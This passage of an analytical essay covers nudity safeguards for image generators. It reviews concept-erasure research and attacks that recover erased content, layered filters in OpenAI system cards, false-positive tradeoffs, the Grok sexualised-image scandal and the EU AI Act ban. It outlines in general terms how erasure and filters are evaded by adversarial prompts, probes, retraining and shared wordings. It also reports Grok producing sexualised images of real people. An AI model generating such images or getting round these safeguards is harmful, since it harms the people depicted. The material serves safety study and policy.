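Methods such as UCE need separate cross-attention layers, which newer generators often lack. FLUX combines text and picture in shared attention layers, and Z-Image Turbo, a model with 6 billion parameters, also processes both with the same weights. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying older erasure methods directly to Z-Image Turbo reduced its pictures to noise, because a change meant to weaken a word also altered the weights used to generate the picture. The paper's method applies the correction only to text tokens, so picture tokens still pass through the original weights.

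EraseAnything++ and Z-Erase both start from the ESD objective. They add a penalty on the network's attention to the forbidden word, and shuffle the words of the training prompts so that the network doesn't just learn to ignore a certain position. Other terms keep the predictions for unrelated prompts close to the original model's.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, worked with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 but used pictures instead of words to define the goal. They took 109 pictures with nudity and had an editing program add clothing to each, leaving the rest of the picture as it was. During training, a program adds noise to the original picture, and the network learns to predict

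target = (noisy original − a × clothed version) / √(1 − a²)

where a again determines how much of the picture remains. This is the usual noise formula, solved for the noise, with the clothed version in place of the original.

Suppose a point has a value of 0.5 in the original and 0.9 in the clothed version, with a = 0.8 and added noise of 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, and the target is (1.0 − 0.72)/0.6, or about 0.47. If the network predicts 0.47, removing that noise gives 0.9, the value in the clothed version. The network learns this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty one, so the erasure should not depend on how a prompt is worded.

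The table summarises the results for nudity. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is for ordinary pictures, and lower is better. The attack success rates are ranges over several attacks.

| Method and model | Nudity before and after | FID before and after | Attack success after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything++, FLUX.1 [dev] | 605 and 182 detections | 21.32 and 21.67 | 23% to 86% |
| Z-Erase, Z-Image Turbo | 649 and 161 detections | 26.33 and 26.46 | 25% to 43% |
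| VisualErase, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.6% and 0% of pictures | 14.0 and 15.5 | 0% to 0.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models, attacks and detectors. For the first two methods, a detector counted body parts in pictures made from 4,703 prompts. The total for EraseAnything++ overstates how much explicit content remained, since 124 of the 182 remaining detections were armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of the most explicit parts (female breasts, genitals and buttocks) fell from 200 to 40. Those 40 remained even though nobody had optimised the prompts to defeat the erasure.

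The results for newer models are much weaker under attack. The attacks on Z-Image Turbo succeeded 82 to 97 percent of the time before erasure. Z-Erase cut the success rate of every attack by more than half, but even the least successful one worked about a quarter of the time. EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rate on only one of four benchmarks in Fan and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it has the lowest on all of them. On one of the other three, a version of ESD had a rate of 11 percent, compared with 23 percent for EraseAnything++.

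### What erasure does to other pictures

Every erasure method has to balance removing a concept against preserving the quality of other images, since a model that produced only noise would never draw the concept. This is especially hard with nudity. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) argue that nudity is more abstract than an object or a painting style, because it often results from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. These cues also appear in pictures of swimmers, dancers and patients.

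Lee and colleagues show the tradeoff in an earlier method that edits only the first layer of the text encoder. On prompts likely to produce nudity, it reduced the nudity rate from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, but the CLIP score for ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive version lowered the nudity rate to 0.75 percent and the CLIP score to 0.187. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to early layers holding basic features that many concepts share. Their own method also changes only the first layer's weights, but it measures success at the last layer, where the encoder has combined the features into a meaning.

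The newer experiments show the same conflict on a smaller scale. UCE left slightly fewer detections on Z-Image Turbo than Z-Erase, 157 against 161, but its FID rose from 26.33 to 38.38. When Jiang and colleagues removed from their own method the term that protects other pictures, detections fell to 148 and the FID rose to 30.04. Farashah and colleagues tried several weights for the two parts of TEA's objective on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The setting that erased most strongly had an average attack success rate of 0.41 percent and a CLIP score of 30.01, while the setting that best protected ordinary pictures had a rate of 4.96 percent and a score of 30.97.

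EraseAnything++ and Z-Erase use a multiplier, as in constrained training, to balance erasing sexual content against preserving unrelated pictures. Each training step erases as much as possible without raising the loss on unrelated pictures by more than a small tolerance. Both teams derive a bound on the total damage to unrelated pictures, and this bound grows with the tolerance, the step size and the number of steps.

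Their method limits how much the quality of ordinary pictures may fall, then erases as much nudity as it can within that limit. Safe RLHF did the reverse, limiting harm and maximising helpfulness. A developer who uses their method can therefore say in advance roughly how much quality the model may lose, but not how much nudity will remain.

Since the image rule concerns real people, a developer could erase identities instead of nudity. Farashah and colleagues used their method, TEA, to erase ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A face classifier then recognised these people in less than 1 percent of the pictures meant to show them, but its recognition rate for 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8 to 82.6 percent. When only one celebrity was erased, the rate for the others was still 89.7 percent, so the drop grows as more people are erased. GLoCE, which adds a separate module for each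 person, preserved the other celebrities better. But an attack with full access to the model recovered erased identities in 38 percent of cases with GLoCE, compared with 4 percent with TEA.

Such a list can't include everyone. It also doesn't help a private person whose face the model never learned, because a user can supply photographs of that person. Removing sexual content from the model protects people who aren't on the list, if the removal works.

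### Whether erased content can return

Most erasure methods change how a model responds to words. Xiang and colleagues used a probe that works without any prompt to test whether a model can still draw nudity after erasure. The probe recovered nudity in 42.4 percent of cases on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 39.0 to 47.5 percent on eight versions altered by earlier erasure methods, so by this measure those methods had removed almost none of the model's ability to draw it.

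Some of these models had seemed nearly perfect in other tests. STEREO, one of the earlier methods, produced no nudity for standard prompts and did so at most 1.1 percent of the time under six attacks that work through prompts or embeddings, but the prompt-free probe succeeded in 47.5 percent of cases. In Farashah and colleagues' comparison, attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded 1.38 percent of the time on average, but the probe recovered nudity from it 44.9 percent of the time. Another attack succeeded in 49.3 percent of cases against AdvUnlearn and in 3.5 percent against the original model. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

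VisualErase reduced the probe's success to zero. An experiment on Van Gogh's style suggests why. The probe recovered the style 66 percent of the time when Xiang and colleagues trained the network only with prompts, 2 percent when they trained it only with an empty prompt, and 0 percent when they used both. This supports their view that erasure has to change what the network draws even without a prompt.

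The result has limits. The same researchers developed the probe and the method, and they tested the method on a model from 2022. A classifier judged the pictures. In some of them, the model had blurred the body instead of clothing it. A blurred picture of a recognisable person may still count as sexualised under the intended rule, even though it shows no explicit nudity.

Erased content can also come back without an attacker. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to a video generator, about 7 percent of the videos whose first frames had no nudity showed it later. The share was about 24 percent when they left out the part of the training that extends the erasure across frames.

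### Open weights and the effort of misuse

None of the attacks in these tests retrains the model. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, and they name resistance to relearning as future work. If erasure has only hidden a concept, relearning it can be much easier than learning it the first time. TEA is particularly exposed because it leaves the drawing network unchanged. The complete system no longer draws nudity for most prompts, but the drawing network still can, and anyone who holds the weights can alter or replace the part that TEA changed.

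Some methods, such as Meta-Unlearning, aim to prevent a model from relearning erased content during further training. In the comparisons by Fan and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, however, Meta-Unlearning left 521 of 605 detections on FLUX and 455 of 649 on Z-Image Turbo. Resistance to relearning is of little use when so much of the content remains. The method was designed for older models, so these figures may not reflect what the idea could achieve on newer ones.

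A monotone network has a similar weakness, since anyone who can edit its weights can make one of them negative. But a bank normally runs its own network and has no reason to sabotage it, and an inspector can detect the change by checking the signs of the weights. The user of an open image model, however, may be the person the rule is meant to stop. No known inspection of the weights can confirm that a model is unable to draw nudity, so developers have to test it by sampling images and trying attacks.

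Publishing weights is also hard to undo. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can replace it as soon as someone finds a new attack. A company that has released the weights can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. For example, erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 today does not affect copies of the original, which have circulated since 2022.

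Defenders of erasure can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Farashah and colleagues describe their motive as harm reduction. Many people who would type a request into a generator would not learn to retrain one, and some would give up after a few failed attempts. Erasure also protects users who don't want sexual pictures but might get one from an innocent prompt. In a hosted service, where users can't access the weights, erasure reduces the number of forbidden pictures that a filter has to catch.

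For open weights, this reply depends on how easily one person's work spreads. If every user has to defeat the erasure individually, even a moderate obstacle prevents a lot of misuse. But one skilled person can restore the ability and publish the altered model, and everyone else then only needs to download it. The remaining obstacle isn't technical, and depends on whether websites agree to host the altered model and how much worse it is than the unfiltered models already available.

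## Filters and refusals around deployed image generators

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can keep the weights private and add checks around the generator. Each check makes mistakes, but a forbidden picture reaches the user only if it gets past all of them. This approach keeps the generator capable, so ordinary pictures of people don't get worse as they did in Stable Diffusion 2. The company can also update a filter as soon as someone finds a way around it.

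OpenAI describes its own checks in system cards, documents about a model's tests and safeguards that it publishes when it releases the model.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo of a colleague, fully dressed, and asks ChatGPT to show her in underwear.

Whether a request proceeds depends first on the user's account. OpenAI (2025) bars children under 13 from its products and tries to stop users it believes are under 18 from creating some kinds of pictures, according to its system card for GPT-4o's image generator. This user is an adult, so the request proceeds.

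OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before it reaches the generator, and can refuse it. The text alone may not be enough to decide whether to refuse, because an underwear shop could send the same sentence with a photo of a model it has hired.

The model that handles the conversation can also decline a request or do something harmless instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons before drawing and that OpenAI trained to turn a violating request into a safe one. For example, it could change the background and leave the clothes alone.

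Other checks examine the uploaded photo. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes comparing uploads with hashes, which are short codes computed from abuse images already known to investigators. Hashes can't match new images, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn to look for unknown abuse material. Neither check flags a holiday photo of a dressed adult. For edits like this one, the Images 2.5 card lists a combined analysis of the photo and the prompt, because each can be harmless on its own.

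If the generator draws the picture, a monitor checks the result before the user sees it. The monitor is a model that takes both text and images as input, and OpenAI trained it to reason about OpenAI's policies.

An image generator's safeguards cannot verify whether the person in a photo consented to an edit, even if the user claims they did. A company that wants to prevent sexualised edits made without consent therefore has to ban something it can detect, such as all sexualised edits of real people's photos. This also stops some users from making such edits to photos of themselves.

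Monitoring continues after the request. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* threatens a permanent ban for any sexual content involving children and, where appropriate, a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Bans limit how many times a user can try to get past the filters. If each forbidden request independently has a 99 percent chance of being blocked, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one forbidden picture. Closing the account after five blocks reduces that chance to about 5 percent, unless the user opens another account. But a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate requests would also block an innocent user five times in about 500 requests, so someone should review the blocks before closing the account.

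### What the system cards report

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture was a violation. OpenAI then measured how many violations each layer would have caught. The table also includes thinking mode, for which OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violations.

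| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both checks missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

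In September, OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, named Sunburst and Flare. Of the hostile prompts, 1.09 percent got a forbidden picture past Sunburst's filters and 1.41 percent got one past Flare's. The rate for Images 2.0 in this test was 1.64 percent, almost twice its April rate, so the choice of prompts and the grading method strongly affect these numbers.

For sexual prompts, the rates were 0.52 percent for Sunburst, 1.04 percent for Flare and 2.07 percent for Images 2.0. These differences are weak evidence of progress, because the percentages match just one, two and four pictures out of 193. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant. If Sunburst did fail once in 193 attempts, its true failure rate on such prompts could be nearly 3 percent.

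Sunburst itself contributed little to safety on sexual prompts. It produced a harmless picture for only 10.4 percent of them, compared with 90.4 percent of political prompts, and the filters had to stop nearly all the rest of the sexual ones. OpenAI counts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a separate category with other rare harms, where Sunburst's failure rate was 1.64 percent. The cards therefore don't give a rate for the rule about sexualised images of real people.

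These rates are all for hostile prompts, and OpenAI warns that they don't show how often forbidden pictures appear in ordinary use. They also depend on the grader, because any kind of forbidden picture that both the grader and the monitor fail to detect is counted as safe. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for Images 2.6, so the Images 2.5 figures no longer describe its newest generator.

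### When layers multiply protection

If three layers each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are independent, only one violation in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If all three miss the same violations, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

In the Images 2.0 figures for instant mode, violations missed by one check were somewhat more likely to be missed by the other. The image check missed 12.7 percent of violations and the prompt check missed 22.8 percent. If these errors were independent, both checks would have missed 2.9 percent of violations (0.127 × 0.228), but the actual figure was 3.9 percent. The prompt check caught 77 percent of all violations but only 69 percent of those the image check missed.

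In thinking mode, the two checks' errors were nearly independent. Together they let through 12.5 percent of forbidden pictures, compared with the 12.0 percent expected if their errors were fully independent. The checks' errors overlapped instead with the model's. The model produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as in instant mode, but the checks missed more than three times as large a share of them. These effects almost cancelled out, so 0.84 percent of all pictures were in violation, compared with 0.87 percent in instant mode. If the checks had worked as well as they did in instant mode, the figure would have been about 0.26 percent.

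A likely reason is that the model learned to avoid the obvious violations, which the filters would have caught anyway, but still produces the ambiguous ones. A safer generator still helps, because the filters have fewer forbidden pictures to catch. But a developer can't estimate the benefit of a new layer by multiplying its error rate by those of the others.

Attackers make the layers' errors overlap further. OpenAI's test used a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker who sees which attempts succeed can keep the wordings that pass every layer and share them. The layers' failures on those wordings are then no longer independent, even if they were in the test.

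### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Filters also stop legitimate requests. If 1,000 out of a million requests break the rule, a classifier that catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 990 requests that break the rule and 9,990 that don't.

| | Requests that break the rule | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 9,990 |
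| Allowed | 10 | 989,010 |

The classifier blocks 10,980 requests, and 9,990 of those, or about 91 percent, are legitimate. This happens because legitimate requests outnumber prohibited ones 999 to 1, even though the classifier is right 99 percent of the time on each kind. For even half of the blocks to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

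These numbers grow as the service handles more requests. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* gives the company's own count of more than 3 billion images a week. If each image came from a separate request and the rates in the example applied, the filter would miss 30,000 violations a week and block almost 30 million legitimate requests.

Adding a second, independent classifier of the same quality and letting either one block a request cuts the expected number of missed violations from 10 to 0.1, but nearly doubles wrongful blocks, to about 19,900. Blocking only when both classifiers agree reduces wrongful blocks to about 100, but raises missed violations to 20. If the rule allows no violations, the developer has to let either classifier block and accept the refusals.

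The share of mistaken blocks also depends on how common violations are. If half of all requests broke the rule, the same classifier would be wrong in only 1 percent of its blocks. A filter that often blocks requests by mistake on an ordinary day can therefore be quite precise during a wave of abuse.

OpenAI's two 2026 cards don't report how often the filters block legitimate requests. The headline figure for Images 2.0 is that 99.1 percent of outputs were safe, but OpenAI counts a picture as safe if it was harmless or if a filter caught it, so a system that refused every request would score 100 percent. OpenAI describes the precision of a separate monitor for dangerous biological information (the share of its blocks that are correct) only as comparable to that of its text systems.

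Outsiders know even less about the classifiers that many companies buy. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that an engineer choosing a detector of child abuse images typically can't find out how many AI-generated ones it misses, or whether its errors vary with gender and skin tone. OpenAI has now published a model card for such a classifier.

### Reports about Google's and OpenAI's tools

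In December 2025, people were using Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis without their consent, Punto Informatico reported. Some had exchanged requests and advice on Reddit. Reddit deleted the posts and closed a forum with more than 200,000 followers after the magazine Wired alerted it.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company's terms prohibit sexually explicit content, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that users may not alter a person's appearance without consent. Punto Informatico suspected that neither company's rules forbade replacing a dress with a bikini. That suspicion fits Google's answer better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's stated rule prohibits any such edit made without consent.

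The reports show that people got past the filters, but not how often. Every example came from someone who succeeded, and nobody counted the failed attempts.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and Grok posts the result publicly. xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok in August 2025, according to TechSpot.

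Grok's new image-editing feature launched on December 29. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses.

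The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in the eleven days to January 8. It counted images as sexualised if they showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, which rest partly on automated analysis. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 percent, and 101 of them appeared to show children. The same rates across all 4.6 million images would give about 3.0 million sexualised images, including about 23,300 that appear to show children.

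The sample is large enough to make the 65 percent figure accurate to within a percentage point, apart from any classification errors. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count, for example. SpaceDaily noted that the CCDH did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number that violated a rule about consent must be lower.

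Other counts using different methods also found very large numbers. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

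Sexualised images were so common that false alarms would have been a weak reason not to filter. If 65 percent of images are sexualised, only about 0.5 percent of the images that the classifier from the base-rate example blocks would be false alarms.

### The restrictions and later tests

X first responded on January 8 or 9 by limiting image generation through Grok on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that the feature would still undress people for anyone who paid. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also promised to block users from creating such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

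Removing the images Grok had already posted took longer. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on January 15.

Conger and colleagues found that by January 22, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

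Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), using prompts that described realistic abuse. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 five days later. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

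With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 percent is too small to show that Grok had improved. The contrast with the other companies is much clearer, and it is consistent with the December reports because Reuters stated the abuse openly in its requests, while the Reddit users were trying to get past the filters.

### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok entirely, according to Hancock (2026) in *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery*. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The Senate also passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images, but it still needed the House's approval in January, when The Decoder published *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

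In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of global revenue. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation.

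Ofcom's case originally covered X's assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and X's duties to protect users from both. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case on October 14 to illegal content and the handling of complaints and reports. The case was then nine months old and still open. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before it can find a breach.

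Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned that current law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots, which leaves a gap in the British investigation. X's January restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where the law is also weakest.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided on December 3, a day after an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the Act's duties should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

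### Technical failure or choice of rule

X puts the responsibility on users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. The company promised to remove such content, suspend accounts and work with the police where necessary. In January it declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's questions about its findings.

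X's own stated rule forbade child sexual exploitation, but Grok posted pictures that researchers classified as sexualised images of children. Either the checks failed or the company had not put adequate ones in place. Punishing users afterwards can't undo this, because Grok had already made and published the pictures.

Even a perfect nudity filter would have let the bikini pictures through. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X said in January that Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which implies that X had allowed such edits until then. The account largely stopped producing bikini pictures within about a week of the rule change, which suggests that X could have stopped them earlier. Grok still drew leotards, as one would expect if the rule named bikinis, although a weak classifier could produce the same result.

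Leaving the app and website out of the restrictions was a choice about where to apply them. The refusals by OpenAI, Google and Meta are also good evidence that the technology to stop openly abusive requests existed.

Outsiders can't measure exactly how much each cause contributed without records of which requests Grok's filters checked and the result of each check. But X appears to have allowed the bikini pictures until mid-January, and a better classifier can't stop pictures that the company's rule permits.

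## Whether the rule can be written down

X's rule against revealing clothing stopped most of Grok's bikini pictures but not its leotard pictures. A rule that stops both has to define what they have in common, and people disagree about whether "sexualised" covers either. Such a rule is much harder to specify than a monotonicity constraint.

European lawmakers have attempted such a definition in detail. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. Point (bb) covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to providers, who put a system on the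 market or into service, and to deployers, who use one professionally.

Point (ba) avoids the word "sexualised" and breaks the idea into smaller conditions. A program can judge some of these from the picture alone, but others require information that no picture contains.

### What a picture can show

Recital 12, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, says that "realistic" describes the person's face, voice or body, not the setting. A photographic picture of a politician standing naked on the Moon is therefore realistic. The generated body doesn't have to match the person's real one, so its inaccuracy is no defence. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Painted portraits and video-game figures are borderline cases, but they can be judged from the picture alone.

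The recital also lists the intimate parts: genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A detector can look for each of these. The list leaves open, for example, how much of a buttock has to show and whether see-through fabric counts as exposure. The word "notably" before the list suggests that it may be incomplete.

There is no such list for sexually explicit activities. Intercourse clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a generated image of a clothed person whose face is covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted such images as sexualised in its study of Grok. A classifier can recognise the fluid, but somebody has to decide whether the picture shows a sexually explicit activity.

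A clearer definition leaves out some harmful pictures. It is easier to test for exposed body parts than for sexualisation, but a picture can humiliate someone without exposing any. The recital excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. The final law kept this limit even though Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, had criticised it in the March 2026 proposals. They pointed out that many of Grok's bikini pictures would not necessarily fall under the ban, although such pictures can cause great harm.

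The ban also treats edits differently from new pictures. An edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual activity. Someone may therefore brighten an existing nude photo or replace its background. The first condition amounts to

exposure(edited picture) ≤ exposure(original picture)

Like monotonicity, this rule compares two things, so a checker given only the edited picture can't apply it. The checker also needs a number for exposure, which has to come from a detector that can make mistakes.

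### Who is in the picture, and whether they agreed

A program can't tell whose face a picture shows without comparing it with reference photos, which exist for celebrities but usually not for a user's colleague. The request often gives more information about who is depicted. If a user uploads a photo or types a name, the person may be identifiable even if she is facing away. A generator can also invent a face that happens to resemble a stranger, and neither the developer nor the user would know.

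Identity detectors make mistakes even with celebrities. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then attacked the model to make it generate her again. A celebrity detector identified her in eight pictures from three of the attacks. The researchers looked at all eight and found none of her recognisable features. They stood to benefit from that judgement, but they kept the detector's count in their results.

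No program that examines only an image's pixels can tell whether the person shown consented to it. Suppose a woman hires a studio to make a nude picture of her with an image generator, and her former partner uses the same generator to make an identical picture without asking her. The program must classify both pictures the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. If 90 percent of such pictures are made without consent, blocking them all would be wrong for 10 percent of them, and allowing them all would be wrong for the other 90 percent.

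The law requires consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and that covers the particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to one picture doesn't permit a second. Under the recital, providers of systems intended to produce intimate pictures should distribute those systems in a way that lets users reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

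A developer could require a digitally signed consent form for each picture. A program can verify the signature exactly, but it can't tell whether the signer is the person depicted or whether a violent partner forced her to sign. The form is a proxy for consent, as a classifier's score is a proxy for nudity. Seck and Maier also warn that verifying consent may endanger privacy, particularly for sex workers. A leak from a database that links their legal names to intimate pictures would put them in danger.

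Point (bb), which does not mention consent, takes its definitions from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The directive also covers people who only appear to be children. Apparent age can be judged from a picture, although people will disagree about many 17- and 19-year-olds. For pictures of a child's sexual organs, the definition depends on whether the purpose is primarily sexual. A medical illustration may show the same anatomy as an abuse image, so the checker may again need information about why someone made the picture.

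### Swimwear, art and medicine

The table applies point (ba) to six pictures of adults. The second column shows whether each picture is of the prohibited kind. Whether the company that runs the generator has broken the law is a separate question.

| Picture | Prohibited kind? | What a checker needs besides the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's holiday photo, edited to show her in an opaque bikini | No | Nothing |
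| The same photo, edited to show her naked | Yes, unless she consented | Who she is and whether she agreed |
| A photographic nude of an invented woman | No | Whether the face belongs to a real person |
| A crude cartoon of a naked politician | No | Nothing, if it is clearly a cartoon |
| An existing nude photo with better contrast | No | The original photo |
| A simulated operation on a real patient's breast | No, if she consented | Her consent, or proof of a medical exception |

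The recital names medical simulations, mammograms and try-on applications as permitted uses if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. It makes an exception for patients who can't consent, for example in an emergency, if medical professionals use the image for diagnosis or treatment. A filter on a public image generator can't detect whether the user is a medical professional.

Art is exempt if it doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. A cubist nude of a living actress is permitted, but a photorealistic one would probably be prohibited without her consent. The artist's intention doesn't matter, which makes the rule easier to apply but leaves less room for satire.

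For the bikini edit, a checker needs nothing else because the answer is always no. Many people would consider that the wrong answer.

### What providers' safeguards must achieve

A provider can break the law in two ways. One is to offer a system intended to generate prohibited material. The other is to offer a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental results don't count. Neither purpose nor consent can be determined from the image alone.

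The law therefore contains a second, much vaguer rule, which classifies systems instead of pictures. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited material. The recital lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. It doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or which prompts a provider should use to measure it.

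Seck and Maier had asked for more than this. They accepted that no safeguard can stop every prohibited picture, but objected that the proposals did not define what would be enough, since providers may interpret "effective" differently. They wanted providers to describe how their safeguards work in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims. The final recital adds the list of measures and the comparison with the state of the art. That comparison becomes stricter as the technology improves, so a compliant system may no longer comply a year later.

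Publishers of open models face a further uncertainty. Under the recital, providers should expect users to circumvent safeguards, but only where this takes no significant technical modification. Retraining a model probably counts as significant modification, but it is less clear whether downloading a version that someone else has retrained does too. According to the recital, corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a provider releases its system, such as an open-source release.

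The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines will supplement the Commission's existing ones on prohibited AI practices. Providers already have to meet the standard, but its details may still change because the guidelines are a draft.

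Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would therefore pay at most €700,000. A vague standard and large fines give providers a reason to block more than the law requires, including lawful art and medical pictures.

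### Two detectors, one set of pictures

Even if lawyers agreed on every word of the rule, developers would still need a program to apply it to pictures. Farashah and colleagues ran two detectors on the same pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] and showed how much the result depends on the choice of program.

NudeNet marks the regions of a picture that show body parts, labels each one and gives it a confidence score. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe if the score for nudity passed a threshold. LlavaGuard, a language model that also takes images as input, rates the whole picture safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories. The researchers counted an unsafe rating only if the category covered nudity or sexually explicit content.

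The table shows the percentage of pictures each detector counted, for three collections of adversarial prompts. The last two columns give the results after the researchers erased nudity by replacing the model's text encoders.

| Prompts | NudeNet, original model | LlavaGuard, original model | NudeNet, after erasure | LlavaGuard, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
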